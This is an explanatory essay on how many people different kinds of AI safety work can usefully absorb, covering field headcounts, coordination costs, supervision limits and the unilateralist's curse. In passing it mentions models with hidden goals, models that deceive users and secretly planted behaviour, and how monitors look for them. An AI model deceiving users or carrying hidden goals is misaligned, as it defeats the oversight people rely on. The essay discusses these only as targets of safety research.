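# Which AI safety work can use many people, and which needs a few specialists

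## What kinds of AI safety work are there, and how many people do them?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. People in the field worry most that humans will lose control of highly capable systems, that someone will use them to make weapons or launch cyberattacks, and that a small group will use them to seize lasting power.

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, counts any work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI as AI safety work, whether or not it is technical. Employers in the field complain that they cannot find the people they need, yet they turn away thousands of applicants. Explaining this starts with the jobs, which differ greatly in how many people they can use.

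### The work

Technical research looks for ways to make AI systems behave as their makers intend and to detect when they do not. One tool is the probe, a small program that reads the activity inside a model and can help detect a hidden goal. This research has many branches. The third annual *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organizes about 800 links. Its compilers, who say they are not specialists in most of this research, spent about two hours on each entry.

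Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A typical one is a set of questions that tests whether a model has knowledge useful for making chemical or biological weapons. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists six papers on such tests and thirteen on how well models carry out long tasks on their own.

Security staff protect AI systems from theft and tampering. They might build an access system that stops any single employee from copying a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need them to run the model elsewhere.

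People in policy and government draft rules for AI, advise on them and enforce them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a US bill that would make developers of the most advanced models hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. On Transformer's reading, nothing in the draft would force the companies to follow the auditors' advice.

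Public campaigners try to change what voters and politicians want. The campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, as do the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

Fieldbuilding means recruiting, training and connecting people who will work on AI safety. For example, BlueDot Impact runs courses, and its seven staff have reached more than 7,000 people. Operations staff run the offices, payrolls and events that everyone else depends on, including conferences. Grantmakers decide which projects get money, and may, for instance, fund a year of a training programme. 80,000 Hours treats grantmaking as a branch of fieldbuilding, and many people do two kinds of work at once. A professor, for example, may publish research and train dozens of students.

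### The headcounts

The most widely used count comes from Stephen McAleese, who estimated in 2022 that the field had about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where one FTE is one person working full time) in technical work and 100 in non-technical work. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) raises the figures to about 600 and 500.

He made a list of organisations, 70 technical and 49 non-technical, and estimated the staff of each. To do so he looked at team pages, at LinkedIn and at what the organisation had published, and then settled on what he calls an "intuitive guess". Adding up the entries in his published list, without the three technical groups that had closed, gives these totals:

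| Category in McAleese's list | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mixed technical research, mostly experimental | 190 |
| Interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| AI security | 21 |
| Other technical research | 89 |
| Governance | 223 |
| Non-technical research | 161 |
| Advocacy | 79 |
| Forecasting, whistleblower support, watchdogs | 26 |

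The non-technical rows add up to 489, slightly below his final figure of 500. The list includes only five small security organisations, but it leaves out the AI companies' security departments.

These categories match the kinds of work only loosely. Fieldbuilding has no category of its own. MATS, which runs a research fellowship, and the shared workspaces Constellation and LISA appear under mixed technical research, with 48 FTEs between them. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears under non-technical research, with 15 FTEs. The list doesn't show how many people do operations.

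McAleese also fitted curves to his figures for 2010 to 2025. Exponential curves fitted the technical figures best, with FTEs growing by 21% a year and organisations by 24%. He fitted straight lines to the non-technical figures and gives growth of roughly 30% a year for both organisations and staff. The 30% must be an average, because a straight line adds the same number every year, so the percentage falls as the total rises.

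These growth rates are all unreliable because the model uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since its founding. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower than it was. A commenter who was around in 2015 thought that at most 30 people did this research then. McAleese's model gave about 50, and McAleese agreed that this was too high.

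The totals for 2022 and 2025 are not directly comparable either. Of the 489 non-technical FTEs counted in 2025, 294 are at organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese put the non-technical total at 100. Some of these organisations had hired since then, but others were missing from his first list, so the fivefold rise is partly the result of a better search. The field also grew. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar went from 45 to more than 300 over the same period.

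Most of McAleese's critics think his 2025 total is too low. Several doubted his figures for the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. He counts 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, but one reader believed Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40. McAleese conceded that his approach could miss many staff who work on safety part of the time. Because it starts from a list of organisations, it will also miss academics who study AI safety in ordinary computer science departments.

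Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep going up. The commenter suggested that McAleese may tend to discover people only after they have worked in the field for years, in which case the present count is probably 50 to 100% too low. McAleese replied that the increase came partly from the change in his model, which weakens the inference, and partly from his longer list of organisations, which is what the commenter suspected.

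No later count of the whole field seems to exist. In 2026, 80,000 Hours still relies on McAleese when it says that more than a thousand people worked full-time on these risks by 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017. Its own guide says that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field had only the 1,100 people McAleese counted, almost all of them would be former BlueDot students, which is hard to believe. The field has probably grown since his count, and BlueDot may define an AI safety role more loosely. These could explain part of the gap, but it also looks likely that he missed hundreds of people. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, also from 80,000 Hours, estimates that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI.

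A newer count, for the companies alone, comes from Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to a summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. McAleese counts 105 people at the first three, both technical and non-technical, and does not list xAI. The counts differ most at OpenAI, where the summary gives around 200 and McAleese gives 25. The tally does not define "safety", so it may include staff who deal with everyday abuse of the products, whom McAleese would not count.

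The field is much smaller under a stricter definition. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, listed everyone they knew to be working directly on how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with human values or instructions. Their list consisted of the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. They described much of the rest of the field as doing indirect work such as evaluations, risk assessment and policy. A commenter objected that lessons from research on current models will carry over to stronger ones, and estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work". People who disagree about whether the field is overcrowded may therefore be defining it differently.

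It is unclear whether a thousand people, or three thousand, is a small number for a problem like AI safety. In the discussion of McAleese's count, one participant compared the field with the Human Genome Project, which employed about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which employed about 2,000. Both figures came from ChatGPT with web search. They suggest that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. Another participant replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

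### Four terms for the value of one more person

The total number of people in the field cannot settle that argument, because employers and applicants care about what one more person would add. Four terms help separate the issues.

Absorption capacity is the number of extra people a kind of work can take on before another person would add little or nothing. A small restaurant kitchen, for example, benefits from a third cook but has no room for a tenth.

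Marginal value is what one more person adds, given everyone already doing the work. For example, a second person can make it possible to carry a sofa upstairs, but a sixth would get in the way.

Counterfactual value is what a person adds compared with what would have happened without them, including who would have been hired instead. A bus driver carries hundreds of passengers a day, but if an equally good driver would otherwise have taken the job, hiring this one makes the passengers no better off.

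Downside risk is the chance that a project or an extra worker makes things worse. For example, a neighbour who rewires your house for free may save you money, but may also start a fire.

Counterfactual value is the hardest to measure, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the person had stayed away. 80,000 Hours estimates it for BlueDot by supposing that the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 former students now in the field 10% more likely to join it. That would be equivalent to about 100 careers, from a team of seven. The 10% is an assumption, and at 2% the estimate would be 20 careers. 80,000 Hours calls 100 a reasonable approximation, but notes that it leaves out students who will join later, those who will leave, and the work of course facilitators who are not on the staff. 80,000 Hours is also a fieldbuilder, so it has an interest in the result.

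### Where the question came from

The worry about finding enough for people to do is older than the present field of AI safety. It began in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. Many of AI safety's early workers and funders came from EA. In a podcast interview, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Nick Beckstead, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, whether the movement should try to attract hundreds of millions of people who each do somewhat more good, or stay closer to an academic community of some thousands. Beckstead leaned towards the smaller community because "this community doesn't have currently a scalable use of a lot of people", though he wanted to keep the other option open for later.

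Beckstead contrasted effective altruism with Teach for America, which trains graduates and places them in American schools. Teach for America had found a problem on which it could use "tons and tons of talented people". It gave them all the same clear instruction, and some of them would go on to understand what was wrong with the school system and fix parts of its policy. The nearest thing effective altruism had was earning to give, which means taking an ordinary job and donating part of the salary. Beckstead did not think the movement needed 2,000 people working on AI strategy. By McAleese's count, the whole AI safety field, technical and non-technical, had reached little more than half that number in 2025.

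Alex Lawsen's *Can the EA community copy Teach for America?* (2019) took up the remark. Lawsen had taught through Teach First, the British version of the scheme, where he met many colleagues who would never otherwise have considered teaching. They joined because the commitment lasted only two years. Someone newly interested in effective altruism could go to a meetup, write a forum post or give a little money, but the next step was to change careers. Lawsen asked whether there was useful work in between, which he called Task Y.

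Others were asking much the same thing, more impatiently. In February 2019 a post on the movement's online forum, *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, complained that it was "really, really hard to get hired by an EA organisation". Posts titled *What to do with people?* and *A List of Things For People To Do* followed in early March. A reader of Lawsen's piece quoted another popular post, whose author had friends who came away from the 80,000 Hours website feeling "demoralized, alienated, and hopeless". The complaints concerned jobs across the whole movement, of which AI safety was only one part, and forum posts cannot show how common such experiences were. But they record the applicants' side of Beckstead's remark. One later commenter on Lawsen's piece doubted that any single task could serve a movement with such varied needs, and thought that work for large numbers of people was more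 likely to exist within a particular cause or career.

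## What makes a task able to use many people?

In *Can the EA community copy Teach for America?*, Lawsen listed the properties that Task Y should have, though he did not know what the task would be. It should be something useful that people can do even if they cannot plan their careers around doing good, perhaps because they live in the wrong country, lack the qualifications or are still students. It should be clearly effective, and stay nearly as effective however many people do it. Those people should also be able to see the good they are doing. Lawsen thought that a task with only some of these properties might also count.

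A task has a high absorption capacity if it stays effective as more people do it. The other two properties affect who would join and how long they would stay. A task can have some of these properties without the others. Almost anyone with a salary can donate, for example, and a good charity can usually use more money, but Lawsen suspected that many donors set up a monthly payment and then forget about it. He also worried that Task Y could become a "stopping stone", because people who would otherwise have changed career might settle for something easier. He had seen small commitments lead to larger ones, but only in himself and a few acquaintances.

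### Splitting a problem up

Two weeks later, Jan Kulveit's *What to do with people?* (2019) proposed a general way to create work for more people, which he called a "hierarchical networked structure". People split a large problem into parts, split those parts again, and link the groups that work on them.

In a movement of 10,000 people, nobody can coordinate everyone one by one, and even 200 local groups are hard to manage from one office. Kulveit suggested 5 to 25 regional coordinators, each dealing with the groups in their area. Research questions can be divided in a similar way. The Center for the Governance of AI, then part of an Oxford institute, had a long research agenda. Kulveit thought its staff should take the most important problems and encourage outsiders, such as participants in the AI Safety Camp training programme, to work on the smaller ones.

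Kulveit contrasted this with effective altruism's habit of looking for the single best action and the best person to do it. When several hundred people with similar degrees all reason this way, they apply for the same few jobs. He roughly estimated that the applicants for some jobs together spent years of work competing for them. Splitting problems up would give these people other useful things to do, although he admitted that, taken to an extreme, it would have them working on obscure questions.

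Kulveit wrote that some important tasks may not divide into parts that a coordinator can hand out, though he thought many practical problems do. He also acknowledged that large structures are hard to redirect, but he thought the movement would benefit from a little of this inertia, because too many people changed their plans whenever its priorities shifted. Inertia seems riskier in AI safety, since a large group built around one technique may outlast the models the technique was meant for.

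Most of the readers' objections were about management. One reader wrote that for every person willing to manage others, a hundred needed managing. Another pointed out that building a hierarchy requires an existing one, which the movement lacked. A third said that the charity evaluator GiveWell had found volunteers unreliable. EA Forum's *Scalably using labour*, a topic page that collects later posts on the question, also links the question to shortages of management and of people to vet projects.

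Kulveit, who had co-founded Wikipedia's Czech chapter, replied that volunteers had built almost all of Wikipedia. He added that one person with enough time makes a large difference. In his view, six volunteers who each give 10% of their time, plus a coordinator who gives 40%, achieve much more than ten volunteers who each give 10%, although the total hours are the same. He based this judgement on experience and had no measurements to support it.

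### Three ways in which contributions combine

Splitting up a problem does not determine the combined value of the contributions. Economists have studied this value for public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who did not help provide them. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) consider whether the concept of public goods helps with the risks of advanced AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

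Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person provides. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) analysed two other possibilities, in which the amount depends on the largest or the smallest contribution. The result of a task can likewise depend on the sum of people's contributions, the largest one or the smallest one.

Work is additive when its total value is roughly the sum of everyone's contributions. Reading records of a model's conversations to find cases where it deceived a user is additive, because two hundred readers get through about twice as many records as one hundred.

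The success of best-shot work depends mainly on the single best contribution. Hirshleifer had in mind a single prize of overwhelming importance that anyone might win. The search for a way to align a superintelligence is largely best-shot, because if one group finds a method that works, the quality of the other proposals matters little.

Weakest-link work depends mainly on the worst contribution. Hirshleifer's example is a chain in which each person makes one link. Protecting a model's weights is often weakest-link work, because a thief who tricks one careless employee may not have to get past the careful ones.

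Suppose that five people make contributions worth 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, and that a sixth person then joins.

| Kind of work | Value with five people | Sixth person contributes 3 | Sixth person contributes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (the sum) | 20 | 23 | 21 |
| Best-shot (the highest) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Weakest-link (the lowest) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Additive work gains from any newcomer who does something useful. Best-shot work gains only from a newcomer who outperforms everyone already there. Weakest-link work cannot gain from a newcomer, and it loses if the newcomer is worse than everyone already there. A manager can improve it only by helping the worst performer or taking that person off the task.

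Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to the programmers and administrators who keep a computer system running. In his model, each person decides how much effort to put in, and some find the work harder than others. As the group grows, the system becomes more reliable if efforts add up and less reliable if the weakest effort decides the outcome. This is because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who finds the work very easy and somebody who finds it very hard.

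In Varian's model, adding people to a group doing additive work does not increase total effort if everyone is identical, because people leave the work to each other. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall even further short in best-shot cases. An employer can reduce the problem by assigning tasks and paying for them, but a volunteer project may not be able to.

Best-shot work sometimes needs a lot of people too. If each researcher has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with a hundred researchers and 87% with two hundred. If nobody can tell in advance who will succeed, it makes sense to let hundreds try. But if one researcher has a 20% chance and the others have 0.1% each, a hundred of the others together have less than a 10% chance. The argument for backing a few specialists therefore depends on how much researchers' chances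 differ and whether funders can recognise the best researchers beforehand. It also depends on whether the attempts are independent, since a hundred people who try the same idea do not get a hundred separate chances.

The same arithmetic makes it dangerous to add people to weakest-link work. If each employee with access to a model's weights has a 1% chance each year of letting someone steal them, the yearly risk of theft is just under 10% with ten employees and 63% with a hundred.

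Large projects usually mix the three kinds. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, lists defence against asteroids as a "single best effort" good, because one country can provide it for everybody. Within that country, many engineers would share the work, and one faulty component could ruin the mission. A best-shot problem may likewise need many people once someone finds an approach that works.

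### The cost of coordination

People who share a task have to keep each other informed. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, a group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to keep in touch. Ten people form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225, so a group five times as large has about 27 times as many pairs.

If the fifty work in five teams of ten and only the team leads talk across teams, the teams contain 45 pairs each, or 225 altogether, and the five leads form another 10. That makes 235 pairs instead of 1,225.

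Adding another layer limits the coordination needed as the organisation grows. Five hundred people who all talk to each other form 124,750 pairs. Fifty teams of ten, with the fifty leads in five groups of ten and the heads of those groups connected to each other, form only 2,485. That is about five pairs per person, the same as for the fifty people in teams. Kulveit's proposal depends on reductions like these.

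Under this structure, a message between two ordinary members of different teams has to go through two leads, or possibly four people with the extra layer, and any of them can delay or garble it. If two teams' work is closely connected, the structure also removes some conversations they need. The figure of 235 is therefore realistic only for a problem that divides into largely separate parts.

Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) made this argument famous among programmers. Brooks wrote that people and months are interchangeable in picking cotton, so twice as many pickers need half the time. Extra people don't speed up a job whose steps have to be done in order. When the parts of a job affect each other, as in most large software projects, the extra communication can take more time than the extra people save. Newcomers also have to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, and somebody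 has to teach them.

In one of his examples, three people have four months to do twelve person-months of work. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. If they misjudged only that part, nine person-months remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them while the other two carry on. At the end of that month, five trained people have one month left to do seven person-months of work.

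Brooks concluded that the product would be as late as if nobody had joined. Training alone would not cause that, because five people would finish the seven person-months in about six weeks, two or three weeks sooner than the original three would have finished. For the newcomers to save no time, dividing the job up again and testing it for longer would have to add three more person-months. Brooks thought this extra work was substantial, but he put no figure on it. He generalised the example into what he called Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", and admitted that he was "oversimplifying outrageously".

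Later studies of software projects mostly measure output per person. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, examined 201 open-source projects with more than 100,000 developers in total. Developers in larger teams each produced less, and changes in how they worked on each other's code could explain the difference. Other researchers had found the opposite in similar data, and Gote and colleagues attribute that result to problems such as poor selection of projects. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated the analysis on part of the data using four extraction tools, and found lower output per person in larger teams with all four.

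A larger team can still get more done in total. The trends Hoess and colleagues fitted imply that in a team twice as large, each developer commits about 30% fewer code changes, so the whole team commits about 40% more. By their other two measures, the team's total hardly rises or even falls a little. These trends don't show what happens when a manager adds someone to a team, because popular open-source projects may simply attract more casual contributors, who would lower the average without slowing anyone else.

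Brooks also described the programmer Harlan Mills's proposal for a ten-person team organised, like a surgical team, to support one expert. A chief programmer designs and writes the software, and a less experienced copilot discusses the ideas and can take over if necessary. The other eight include a tester, an editor, an administrator and somebody who builds tools. Work that depends on one or two people can use several more this way, though few of them will do the work that attracted them to the field.

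Large teams may also produce a different kind of research. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a preprint of a 2019 *Nature* paper, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software products. Their "disruption index" for a paper is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. A score near 1 means the paper displaced earlier work, and a score near −1 means it developed that work further.

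Wu and colleagues found that as teams grew from one person to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject. They concluded that science needs both large and small teams.

Huang and Xie (2026) dispute this finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They point out that larger teams cite more references. A longer reference list makes it more likely that a later paper will cite one of those references too, which lowers the disruption score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size. It also rose with team size on their new measure, which compares a paper with one reference at a time.

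Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that the new measure wrongly counts development as disruption. Their example is a 1995 paper that extended a discovery about ultracold gases from rubidium to sodium and later won a Nobel Prize. The paper scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new measure. When they compared papers with the same number of references, they still found that teams were more likely than single authors to produce work that strongly developed earlier ideas. In an earlier defence, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argued that small teams' disruptive work can take a decade or more to show its effect. This is a weak answer to Huang and Xie, whose result held when they counted citations over periods from two to thirty years.

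This dispute is little help in deciding how large an AI safety team should be. Huang and Xie say that their data cannot show the effect of adding an author. Wu and colleagues' original finding had exceptions, including computing, the field that produces much AI safety research. Computing researchers publish mainly at conferences that the database of papers did not cover. The time a team spends on communication and training is a better reason to keep it small.

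### How many newcomers can a field train?

A research field has to train its newcomers, as Brooks's project did. The field's supervision capacity is the number of newcomers its experienced people can direct well at once. Interviews with research teams suggest that good supervisors are scarce. The numbers below are invented to show how the limit works.

Suppose that a field has 100 senior researchers and that each can supervise three juniors, so there is room for 300 juniors at once. If training takes three years, 100 places open each year. If 30% of juniors go on to become seniors, the field gains 30 new seniors a year. Increasing the number of applicants from 500 to 5,000 a year would raise the number rejected from 400 to 4,900 but would not produce any more seniors.

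The number of new seniors each year equals the number of seniors, times the number of juniors each can supervise, divided by the years of training, times the share of juniors who become senior. The table shows the effect of changing one of these numbers at a time.

| Change | Places a year | New seniors a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 |
| 5,000 applicants instead of 500 | 100 | 30 |
| 200 seniors instead of 100 | 200 | 60 |
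| Four juniors per senior instead of three | 133 | 40 |
| Two years of training instead of three | 150 | 45 |
| 45% become senior instead of 30% | 100 | 45 |

In practice, these numbers affect each other. A senior who supervises four juniors has less time for each. If that lowers the share who become senior from 30% to 22.5%, the field is back to 30 new seniors a year. A larger pool of applicants could raise that share by letting employers be more selective. But reading 5,000 applications at twenty minutes each takes nearly 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year, and the best judges of applicants are often the people who supervise.

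Supervision also takes time away from research. If each junior needs a tenth of a senior's week, the 100 seniors together give up the equivalent of 30 full-time jobs of their own work. They do this partly for later growth, because new seniors can supervise juniors of their own. If nobody leaves, the number of seniors grows from 100 to 190 in three years, or about 24% a year.

V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories estimated that a large project can increase its staff by 30% a year, according to the notes to Brooks's book (O'Reilly, *Notes and References*). He thought faster growth strains the informal contacts through which people find out what is going on. This is one manager's estimate for large software projects, and a research field may have a different limit.

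The number of juniors per senior may be the easiest number to change, because it depends so much on the task. A senior might manage three juniors when they have to discuss every new idea together, or thirty when the juniors follow written instructions. The second arrangement is close to what Beckstead admired about Teach for America.

### Four tests for a task

Whether a task can use many people depends first on whether it divides. Brooks set the maximum number of workers at the number of independent subtasks. One way to test whether a part is independent is to try writing instructions for it without explaining the rest of the task. For reading conversation records for signs of deception, the instructions can be a definition of deception and some examples. Developing a new theory of how models acquire goals is harder to divide, because each person needs to know their colleagues' latest ideas.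 Specialists can sometimes make a task divisible, for instance by turning a vague worry about models into a list of behaviours that other people can look for.

A task can also use more people when their results are quick to check. Suppose 100 volunteers each report a possible flaw in a model, ten of the flaws are real, and each real one saves the experts five hours of searching. If a report takes an hour to check, the experts spend 100 hours to save 50, but if it takes six minutes, they spend only 10. Quick checks also let a project discard bad contributions before they do harm. Wikipedia can accept edits from strangers partly because any reader can undo a bad one.

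A task that is easy to check may still need a lot of supervision. Automated checks can show within seconds whether a program works, but a beginner may need weeks of help to write it. So the third test is how many hours of an experienced person's time each newcomer takes up, and whether the newcomer's work is worth more than what that person would otherwise have done in those hours. A newcomer whose work isn't worth that time in the first month may be well worth having after a year.

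The last test is how much damage one poor contribution can do. If someone misreads a conversation record, the mistake affects only that record, and a second reader can correct it. But someone who gives a password to a thief may lose the whole model. Public campaigns and policy work are also risky, since one person's blunder can hurt others who work on the same cause. When one mistake can do this much damage, a check helps only if it happens in time, because stolen model weights can't be taken back the way a faulty test question can be removed a week later.

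## How can more people make things worse?

Safety work can do harm even when nobody is careless. A good technique may help someone build a more dangerous AI, and a good researcher may make a reckless company look responsible. Each newcomer is also one more person who can decide alone to do something everyone else in the field has ruled out.

### Speeding up AI

Much of what makes an AI system safer also makes it more useful, which earns its maker more money to build the next one. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers did much of the early work on it because they wanted a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, whose success drew money and competitors into the industry.

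Interpretability research may have helped AI developers too. The 2023 paper introducing Hyena, a type of language model meant to handle long texts with less computation, cited several interpretability papers. One was Anthropic's work on induction heads, small mechanisms that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The citations don't prove that Hyena's designers needed this work.

A reader once asked 80,000 Hours about the general worry that more people could make things worse. 80,000 Hours replied that people who try to make AI safer will on average succeed, even if they sometimes get it wrong, and that it is hard to believe the world would be safer if nobody had done any safety research. Both replies are about the field as a whole, so they are little help to someone choosing between projects. The reader answered that companies will pay for interpretability anyway, because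 they need it to sell powerful models, and that 80,000 Hours could therefore direct people to work more central to safety.

Some researchers propose measuring how each new technique affects both safety and general ability. For example, a technique might make it easier to detect behaviour that someone has secretly planted in a model, without changing the model's scores on ordinary tasks. These measurements would catch techniques that speed up AI development directly by making models more capable, but would miss a technique that adds no ability and makes the model's developer confident enough to release it sooner.

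### Spreading dangerous information

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it. They believed that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending it was worth the risk that the article would help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), who retell the story in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, think it is perhaps too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

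AI safety work also produces dangerous information. To test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator has to work out which steps an amateur would find hardest. A detailed report on the test could save an attacker the same effort.

But outsiders can't check a secret test, and people who build defences need to know what they are defending against. After two studies that some thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals adopted a compromise. They agreed to screen papers for easily misused information and to take outside advice before publishing them. Evaluators can do something similar by publishing a model's scores and keeping the questions secret. This works only as long as everyone who has the questions cooperates.

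### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia, and it took only one who thought it was a good idea. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each of several people or groups can do something that affects everyone without the others' agreement. Each estimates whether the act would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too favourable. The act happens if even one group thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. This can go wrong even if nobody is selfish or biased.

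Suppose an act is harmful and each group has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n groups acts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table compares this with two cases in which groups share their mistakes.

| Groups able to act | Independent mistakes | Each set of ten groups shares its mistakes | All groups share their mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
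| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 23% | 5% |

AI safety groups often read the same essays and take money from the same funders, so the 92% figure is probably too high for fifty of them. But if these shared influences lead all fifty to make the same mistake, they may all act on it, with no group left to object.

The size of the harm also matters. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each group's estimate equals the true value of the act plus a random error drawn from a bell curve. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), a single group has a 16% chance of mistaking the act for a beneficial one. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four groups, and with fifty it is almost certain that somebody will. If the harm is three times as large, the chance with fifty groups is under 7%. On these assumptions, the curse mostly produces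 mildly harmful acts, but large errors about a new technology may well be more common than a bell curve predicts.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies, starting with discussion. Groups that share their evidence and reasoning may come to agree. But discussion takes time, the groups may not know about each other, and some may want to keep secret the information they would need to share.

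A group that can't consult the others can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. Its decision matters only if everyone else has held back, so it should ask how good the act is likely to be if its own estimate is the highest. Sensible bidders at an auction reason this way and bid less than they think the item is worth. In one worked example, projects are as likely to be harmful as beneficial. If only one group can act, it should go ahead whenever it expects any benefit. If two can, each should require an expected benefit of about half the typical error in its estimates, and if four can, about the full typical error. Bostrom and colleagues concede that few real decisions come with such numbers. Still, a newcomer with an idea that nobody seems to have tried can find out whether others considered it and decided against it.

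Another remedy is for each group to keep its own opinion but accept a common decision. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". The groups might follow an existing law or custom, or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each could choose to act only if it thinks a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though hardly anyone would accept this rule. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

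If five groups each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to take a harmful action, the chance that at least one takes it is 23%, but the chance that a majority votes for it is only about 0.1%. If the groups share all their mistakes, voting leaves the chance at 5%.

Giving every group a veto would create the opposite problem. If each of fifty groups has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a good project to be harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is 92%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a version of the same curse.

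Bostrom and colleagues also consider whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have approved, and that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures. They accept that more conformity would make things worse where people already defer too much.

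### Open Philanthropy's survey

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, wanted to fund better measurements of what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer, because the measurements might reveal commercial uses, attract investment, and help researchers improve their models faster. She thought the benefits were larger. Good measurements could convince people that powerful AI was coming soon, if it was, and would make it possible to require precautions once a model reached a certain level of ability.

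Cotra asked 47 people for their views to find out whether she was about to fall for the unilateralist's curse. All were relatively senior and had worked full-time for several years on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. She tried to include academics, AI company staff and policy specialists, and to cover the main schools of thought. She gave each person one page on the risks and benefits and four pages on the kinds of project she expected to fund.

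Thirty people replied to the survey, a response rate of 64%. It first asked for their instinct before they had thought hard or deferred to anyone. Sixteen liked the idea, and 11, about 37%, felt torn or found it complicated. The other three disliked it or had no particular instinct. When asked how far their view was their own, 25 answered four or five on a five-point scale.

The main question was whether the funding would do more good than harm overall. Of the 30 respondents, 25 answered "positive" or "lean positive", four had no idea and one leaned negative. Cotra concluded that 29 of them would not vote to stop her. Open Philanthropy launched the programme as two calls for proposals.

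Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had been opposed, a majority would still have been in favour, by 25 to 18. But several answers came with conditions. Oliver Habryka, who leaned positive, thought that paying for a $5 million training run on game environments would be bad, but that smaller experiments costing under $1 million were probably good. Nate Soares had no idea whether the programme would help. He feared that the tests would give a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do if they revealed danger.

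A critic said that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, she chose the participants herself, and the survey was not anonymous. She also began her email by saying that she wanted to launch the programme. Some participants may have been reluctant to tell a major funder that her project was harmful, and people who thought the whole field was harmful were unlikely to be on the list.

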